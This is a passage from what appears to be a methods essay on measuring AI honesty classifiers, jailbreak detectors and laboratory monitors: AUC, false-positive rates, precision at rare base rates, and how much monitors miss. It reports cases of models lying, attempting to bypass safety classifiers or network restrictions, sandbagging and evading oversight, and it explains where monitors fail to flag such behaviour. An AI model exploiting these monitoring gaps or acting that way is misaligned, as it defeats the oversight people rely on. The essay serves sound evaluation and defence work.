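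Usher-Smith and colleagues say that where a disease is rarer, a test typically has lower recall, because more of the cases are mild, and a lower false-positive rate, because fewer healthy people are close to having the disease. If honesty classifiers behaved this way, they would miss a larger share of lies in deployment than in testing but raise fewer false alarms per honest output. Ho and colleagues also expect the false-positive rate to be lower in deployment when the benign cases in a test are deliberately difficult. The available evidence on language-model classifiers suggests that the rate is instead higher in deployment, because researchers often set thresholds on honest or harmless text that is easier to classify than real traffic.

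Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (*Beyond AUROC*, 2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. They set thresholds that flagged 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection, then applied the same thresholds to prompts from real users. One detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless user prompts, depending on the language model it was monitoring. If recall stayed the same, the odds that an alarm is correct would be 2.3 to 5.4 times lower than those calculated from the 5% rate.

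The thresholds came from only 200 prompts, so chance could explain a false-positive rate of up to about 9%, but most of the results were above that. Thresholds set on equally small samples of real users' prompts were also more reliable. One likely cause is that two of the detectors, including a linear probe, had used prompts from the same curated collection as examples of harmless text and gave such prompts lower scores. Resetting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the false-positive rate back to about 5%, but the share of attacks that the probe caught, averaged over 12 kinds of attack, fell from 95% to 71% on one model and from 77% to 40% on another.

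Hollinsworth and colleagues found a similar result with lie detectors. They trained detectors on MASK, a collection of prompts that put a model under pressure to lie, and tested them on DolusChat. With thresholds set to catch 90% of lies, detectors on the Qwen family of models flagged more than 30% of truthful answers, while most detectors trained on DolusChat itself flagged under 3%. If one answer in a thousand is a lie, those false positive rates give precisions below 0.3% and above 2.9%, respectively.

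The most complete comparison of a forecast with real use comes from satellite images. Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers*, describe a service that searches radar images for internal waves, which travel beneath the ocean's surface. They estimate that about one image in twenty shows such a wave. They built a test set with that base rate, fixed the threshold in advance and scored the test set once:

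| | Sealed test set | Images verified about ten days later | Five weeks of live use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.993 | 0.987 | 0.933 |
| False-positive rate | 0.34% | 1.0% | about 4% |
| Precision | 92.7% | 81.0% | 79.4% |
| Share of images with a wave | 5% | 5% (after adjustment) | 18.6% |

In the second column, the false-positive rate has tripled while the AUC has barely moved. The live precision looks similar to the one before it, but the images that experts reviewed in live use contained far more waves, which should have raised it. Converting the sealed result to a base rate of 18.6% gives 98%, so about one alarm in 50 should have been false, and in fact one in five was. (The false-positive rate of 4% follows from the published counts.)

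The classifier may have deteriorated less than the live figures suggest. The review queue favours images with high scores, so its wave-free images are harder to classify than average. Pinelo and colleagues therefore warn against applying the live figures to the whole stream of images.

### Labelling a sample of the alarms

Once a classifier is in use, its operator can measure precision directly by checking a random sample of flagged outputs. If 100 of 200 sampled alarms are correct, the 95% confidence interval for precision is 43% to 57%. For the example detector, about 10 of 200 would be correct, giving an interval of 3% to 9%. That interval is wide relative to the estimate, but it rules out the 98% from a balanced test set.

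The same sample gives a good estimate of the false-positive rate. The share of all outputs that are false alarms is the flag rate multiplied by 1 minus the precision. When dishonesty is rare, almost all outputs are honest, so this share is nearly the false-positive rate. For the example detector, it is 1.049% × 95.2%, or about 1.0%.

For this to work, every alarm must have a known chance of selection. If reviewers start with the highest-scoring alarms, as they often do, they will measure a higher precision than the precision across all alarms.

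Reviewers also need evidence of what is true. Huang and colleagues had official calendars, and a coding agent's action log can serve the same purpose. Statements about what the model believed or intended are much harder to check. Even with good evidence, the measured precision can depend on how a correct flag is defined. For example, one category in OpenAI's analysis covers cases where the model left out citations that its instructions required, and in many of those cases there was nothing relevant to cite.

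Recall is much harder to measure, because it depends on the lies that the classifier missed. The example detector leaves 98,951 outputs unflagged, of which 50, or about one in 2,000, are dishonest. Someone who read 1,000 of these outputs at random would have a 60% chance of finding no lies. Finding none would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with zero to about 300 missed lies, which corresponds to a recall between 14% and 100%. To find ten of the missed lies, someone would have to read about 20,000 unflagged outputs.

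The labelled alarms show that the detector catches about 50 lies per 100,000 outputs, so the base rate is at least that high. The alarms alone can't show how many lies the detector misses. There could be 50 lies per 100,000 outputs, all of them caught, or 5,000, of which it catches 1%.

Treating unflagged outputs as honest makes recall look better than it is. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, a paper on medical screening trials, gives an example in which missed cases are counted as healthy and the observed recall is 14% above its true value. The error could be far larger for dishonesty, because a missed lie may never be discovered, whereas a missed disease often causes symptoms later.

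Reviewers can reduce the work by reading more of the outputs that score just below the threshold and weighting the results to correct for this. In the example, the outputs between the thresholds for false-positive rates of 1% and 10% contain 35 of the 50 missed lies, and lies are nearly eight times as common there as among all unflagged outputs. This sampling helps least with lies that the classifier scores like ordinary honest text, which matter most for recall in practice. Planting known lies in the traffic avoids the search, but it measures recall only for the kinds of lies that someone thought to plant.

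Comparing the recall of two detectors is easier, because the total number of lies cancels out. Suppose both monitor the same traffic and raise 1,000 alarms each, and their precision, estimated from labelled samples, is 5% and 7.5%. The first catches about 50 lies and the second about 75, so the second has about 1.5 times the recall, whether the traffic contains 100 lies or 10,000.

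## What honesty classifiers report and what a full report needs

To predict how well a classifier will do at a new base rate, a reader needs either its recall and false-positive rate at the same threshold, or its precision and the base rate of its test set. Many publications on honesty classifiers give neither pair. Research papers tend to lead with the AUC, while companies that monitor their own models tend to report recall on a few known cases, or how often the monitor raised a flag. Each of these numbers is useful for some purpose, and readers go wrong mainly when they use one for a different purpose.

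### Comparing representations

*Beyond Liars' Bench* investigates which layers and features of a model carry the clearest signs of lying, and how much this depends on the kind of lie. It tests seven types of probe on four sets of lies from Liars' Bench (2025), a benchmark whose lies differ in the model's reason for lying and in what the lie is about. It uses the AUC because this measures how well a probe separates lies from honest answers without depending on a threshold. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) give another reason for using the AUC in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They compare two ways of fitting a probe, only one of which produces scores centred on zero, so a single threshold wouldn't allow a fair comparison.

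The AUC can also reveal a probe that separates lies from honest answers but ranks them in the wrong order. In one set from Liars' Bench, the model falsely denies having hazardous knowledge. A logistic regression probe had an AUC of 0.13 on that set, so lies usually scored lower than honest answers. Its recall at the default threshold was zero, which could equally have come from a probe that had learned nothing.

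The default threshold is a predicted probability of 0.5, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* reports recall there without a false-positive rate. The AUC does put a lower limit on that rate. If recall is t at a false-positive rate of f, the ROC curve is at least t high everywhere to the right of f. The AUC is then at least t·(1 − f), which gives

f ≥ 1 − AUC / t

The last column of this table applies the formula to the logistic regression probe, at the deeper of the two layers tested in a Mistral model:

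| What the model lies about | AUC | Recall at the default threshold | Lowest possible false-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Itself, when told to convince the user | 0.84 | 99% | 15% |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.56 | 10% | 0% |
| Multiple-choice answers in harmful contexts | 0.31 | 76% | 59% |
| Having hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0% | 0% |

The probe must have flagged at least 59% of the honest answers to reach its recall of 76%. If one answer in a thousand were a lie, precision would be below 0.7% even in the first row.

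Bajwa and Poesio come closer to a full report. They give each AUC with a 95% confidence interval and, for test sets with at least 100 negatives, add recall at a 1% false-positive rate. This excludes one of their two outside tests of deception, which has 27 honest examples. The other has 371, so a 1% limit allows at most three false alarms.

Their deception probes had AUCs between 0.57 and 0.72 and caught only 2% to 8% of deceptive examples at the 1% limit. The AUC alone would not have ruled out a useful detector, because one that caught 44% of lies with no false alarms and guessed randomly on the rest would also have an AUC of 0.72.

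### Choosing a detector

A paper that recommends a detector needs to show more than a paper that compares representations. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector that uses only text. It splits the information a model received into single facts, and a language model then scores how far the response omits, distorts, evades or obscures each one. The detector combines these scores into an overall index of deception.

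Cai and colleagues tried 15 language models as the scorer. The AUC ranged from 0.875 with DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.974 with Claude Opus 4.6, which helps readers choose a model. With GPT-4o as the scorer, the AUC was 0.935 overall, 0.989 on healthcare and 0.891 on education. The two human annotators also agreed least on education (78% of responses, compared with 92% overall), so some of the apparent errors there may come from the labels.

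Their main test set has 600 responses, of which 47% are deceptive. The other 316 are honest, which is too few to measure a false-positive rate of 1% with much precision, or a rate of 0.1% at all.

The published margins of error are also too small for choosing between detectors. The AUC of 0.935 has a standard deviation of 0.001, which probably measures variation between repeated runs on the same responses. A new sample of 600 responses could easily move the AUC by 0.02 in either direction. The best earlier method scored 0.931. Because both methods judged the same responses, the comparison between them is more precise than the 0.02 margin suggests, but a lead of 0.004 is still weak evidence that the newer method is better.

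One of the other comparisons favours the new detector because the simplest baseline uses a language model's yes-or-no verdict instead of a graded score. The baseline's ROC curve therefore has only one point between the two corners, and its AUC of 0.899 is the average of its recall and specificity. A graded score can gain AUC by ranking outputs more finely, even if it leads to no better yes-or-no decisions.

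*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* uses the AUC to argue that probes matched to the kind of deception substantially reduce the burden of false positives. On one dataset of lies about known facts, a matched probe raised the AUC from 0.374 to 0.697. The conclusion may hold at some thresholds, but an equal-spread detector with an AUC of 0.697 would catch less than 6% of lies at a false-positive rate of 1%.

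Cooney and colleagues describe a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a detector is one of several tools for auditing a model, and a moderate signal is enough. Under the strong hope, it supports confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has some hidden goal. They conclude that current detectors fall far short of the strong hope.

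Their main measure, balanced accuracy, can be the same for detectors with very different false-positive rates. On models trained to lie, their best detector was a language model that reads the written reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82, so its recall exceeded its false-positive rate by 64 percentage points. Recall and the false-positive rate could be 65% and 1%, or 82% and 18%. If one output in a thousand were a lie, precision would be 6% in the first case and 0.5% in the second.

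Low balanced accuracy can also mislead. Cooney and colleagues note that Liars' Bench found balanced accuracy near chance in many settings. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the example detector has a balanced accuracy of 0.54, yet nearly half of its alarms are correct at a base rate of one in a thousand.

### Scoring monitors at the laboratories

OpenAI measures what it calls monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can work out what a model did from its reasoning, its actions or both. The score is the squared geometric mean, which OpenAI writes as g-mean²:

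g-mean² = recall × specificity

The score is the chance that the monitor classifies both a random positive and a random negative correctly. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and random guessing scores at most 0.25. The score doesn't depend on the base rate, so OpenAI can average it over tests with different shares of positives.

The score is much less suitable for deciding whether to run a monitor on rare events. A monitor with 90% recall and a 15% false-positive rate scores 0.765, and one with 77% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate scores 0.769. At a base rate of one in a thousand, the first monitor's precision is 0.6% and the second's is 44%.

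OpenAI also looks at recall and specificity separately, which can help show why the score fell. In the GPT-5.5 system card, it fell on two tests that use health questions. On one, specificity dropped because the monitor mistook an answer the model had only considered for the one it chose. On the other, recall dropped because the patient's own diagnosis influenced the model's answers, but the model's reasoning did not visibly rely on it. A better monitor might fix the first problem, but the second lies in the model's reasoning.

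In its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI withholds some scores when a test has fewer than three positives. Three is a low minimum, because a monitor that catches three out of three could have a true recall as low as 29%. On one test, most of the difference between two models came from two missed cases, and OpenAI did not consider the difference a meaningful improvement.

For the monitor that looks for misbehaviour in coding tasks, the GPT-5.5 card gives recall on real internal transcripts that OpenAI had labelled by hand:

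| Transcripts | Number | Recall at severity 3 or above | Recall at severity 2 or above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity 3 | 21 | 97.6% | not given |
| Borderline severity 3 | 63 | 69% | 98.2% |

The monitor classified each of the 21 transcripts ten times, so 97.6% means 205 correct verdicts out of 210. With a sample size of 21, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 81% to 100%. Treating all 210 verdicts as independent would narrow it to 95% to 99%, but repeated verdicts on the same transcript are not independent. OpenAI does not say how it found the 21 transcripts. People there mainly review transcripts that the monitor has rated 3 or 4, so if the 21 came from that review, the recall figure leaves out cases that the monitor rated too low to be reviewed.

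OpenAI's discussion of these results gives no false-positive rate or precision. The flag rate of 0.01% in simulated coding work means the false-positive rate there was at most about 0.01%, but precision could be almost anything. Most of the flags were right if nearly one result in 10,000 was severe, but about 99% of them were wrong if only one in a million was. OpenAI's reviewers already read these flags, so publishing the share they upheld would show the precision with little extra work.

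The card also includes a test that few other publications attempt. OpenAI removed one category of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions to see how the monitor would rate misbehaviour that nobody had anticipated. Of the cases it normally rates as severity 3, 95% still received at least a 2, but fewer than half received a 3. Reviewers concentrate on 3 and above, so most such cases would probably go unread. Reading everything from severity 2 upwards would catch them, but could mean far more work. OpenAI says it is developing further stages to pick out the unusual cases among the lower ratings.

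Such tests don't measure recall in ordinary use. According to SecurityBrief, a trade news site, OpenAI has acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure how much its monitoring misses on open-ended real traffic.

The GPT-6 Astra card effectively gives a precision for severity 4, the level for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. Outside synthetic tests, that precision is zero, because every alarm so far has been false. If no such plan has yet occurred, every alarm outside those tests has to be false, so zero precision isn't a good reason to switch the alarm off. Only synthetic tests can measure recall in that case. OpenAI also describes the thresholds for its external monitoring as conservative, which could mean that they allow few false alarms or few misses. A false-positive rate would show which meaning is correct.

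Anthropic reports how often its monitoring detects misbehavior. For Claude Opus 5, it found attempts to bypass safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. It found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and no evasion of oversight. For Claude Mythos 5.1, it found no long-horizon strategic deception.

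The lower a monitor's recall, the less we can conclude about the base rate when it finds nothing. If a monitor with recall r finds nothing in n outputs, the 95% upper limit on the base rate is about 3 / (n·r). For a million outputs, that limit is three per million with perfect recall and 60 per million with a recall of 5%.

When estimating a rate, it can make sense to favour precision over recall. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* prioritised avoiding false positives among its severe cases. After one model had judged a session, a second model made the best case for the agent's innocence and decided whether to overturn the verdict. This second review makes it more likely that the severe cases are real, but any verdicts it wrongly overturned would make the paper's estimate of 1.8% too low. The paper also includes the full instructions to the judge, which had to mark verdicts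 that could have gone either way.

### A model report

To illustrate a full report, suppose the example detector's developer chooses three thresholds, then tests the detector on separate data containing 1,000 dishonest and 100,000 honest outputs. The counts are hypothetical, but they match the detector's score distributions.

The report should first define dishonesty and state who labelled the outputs and how often the labellers agreed. It should then state the unit of measurement. Here, every figure counts complete responses, whereas Zhang and colleagues mixed trajectories and turns. Of the honest outputs, 80,000 come from ordinary chat and 20,000 from coding tasks. The AUC is 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.94 to 0.96.

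The main table covers the three thresholds, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| False-positive rate | Recall | False alarms per million honest outputs | Precision, base rate 1% | Precision, base rate 0.1% | Precision, base rate 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 50% (47–53%) | 10,000 (9,400–10,600) | 34% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 22% (20–25%) | 1,000 (800–1,200) | 69% | 18% | 2.2% |
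| 0.01% | 8% (7–10%) | 100 (50–180) | 89% | 45% | 7.6% |

The precision figures have sampling error too. At a base rate of 0.1%, the middle row's precision of 18% has an interval of about 15% to 22%. The 45% in the row below has a wider interval, 30% to 61%, because it depends on only ten false alarms. Uncertainty about the base rate usually matters more. In the middle row, precision falls from 69% in the first precision column to 2.2% in the last.

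A developer with only 1,000 honest outputs should report the first row and omit the other two, much as Bajwa and Poesio do when they have too few negatives.

The second table breaks down the results at one threshold, the one for a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

| Outputs | Number | Flagged | Share flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dishonest: false claims | 600 | 186 | 31% (27–35%) |
| Dishonest: omissions | 300 | 33 | 11% (8–15%) |
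| Dishonest: evasive wording | 100 | 3 | 3% (1–8%) |
| Honest: ordinary chat | 80,000 | 20 | 0.025% (0.015–0.039%) |
| Honest: coding tasks | 20,000 | 80 | 0.40% (0.32–0.50%) |

Together, these rows give the same 22% recall and 0.1% false-positive rate as before, but they would change some decisions. Someone who wants to monitor only coding tasks would have a false-positive rate of 0.4%. If recall stays at 22% and one output in a thousand is dishonest, precision on those tasks will be about 5% instead of 18%. Someone worried about evasive wording would be better off with another detector.

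The four positions on measuring classifiers ask for different parts of this report:

| Part of the report | What it is for | Who asks for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC with its interval | Comparing probes or detectors on the same outputs before anyone has chosen a threshold | Defenders of the ROC curve |
| Recall at several low false-positive rates | Choosing a detector that will run at a strict threshold | Those who measure only the left-hand edge of the ROC curve |
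| False alarms per million honest outputs | Estimating the workload, and preventing readers from dismissing 0.1% as negligible | The same group, and supporters of the PR curve |
| Precision at several base rates | Predicting what share of alarms will be correct | Supporters of the PR curve |
| The threshold in use, and how many false alarms a missed lie is worth | Deciding whether to run the detector at all | Those who start from costs |
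| Unit, sources, counts and breakdowns | Judging whether the other figures apply to a new setting | All four, since each of their measures depends on these |

The model report doesn't include a PR area, because the main table already gives points on the PR curve at three base rates. A developer who adds the area should state the base rate and the calculation method.

Once the detector is running, its developer can also report the share of real outputs it flags and the precision in a random sample of those flags. The developer should state which model was monitored and over what period, because a new model or a new kind of task can change these figures even if the detector stays the same.
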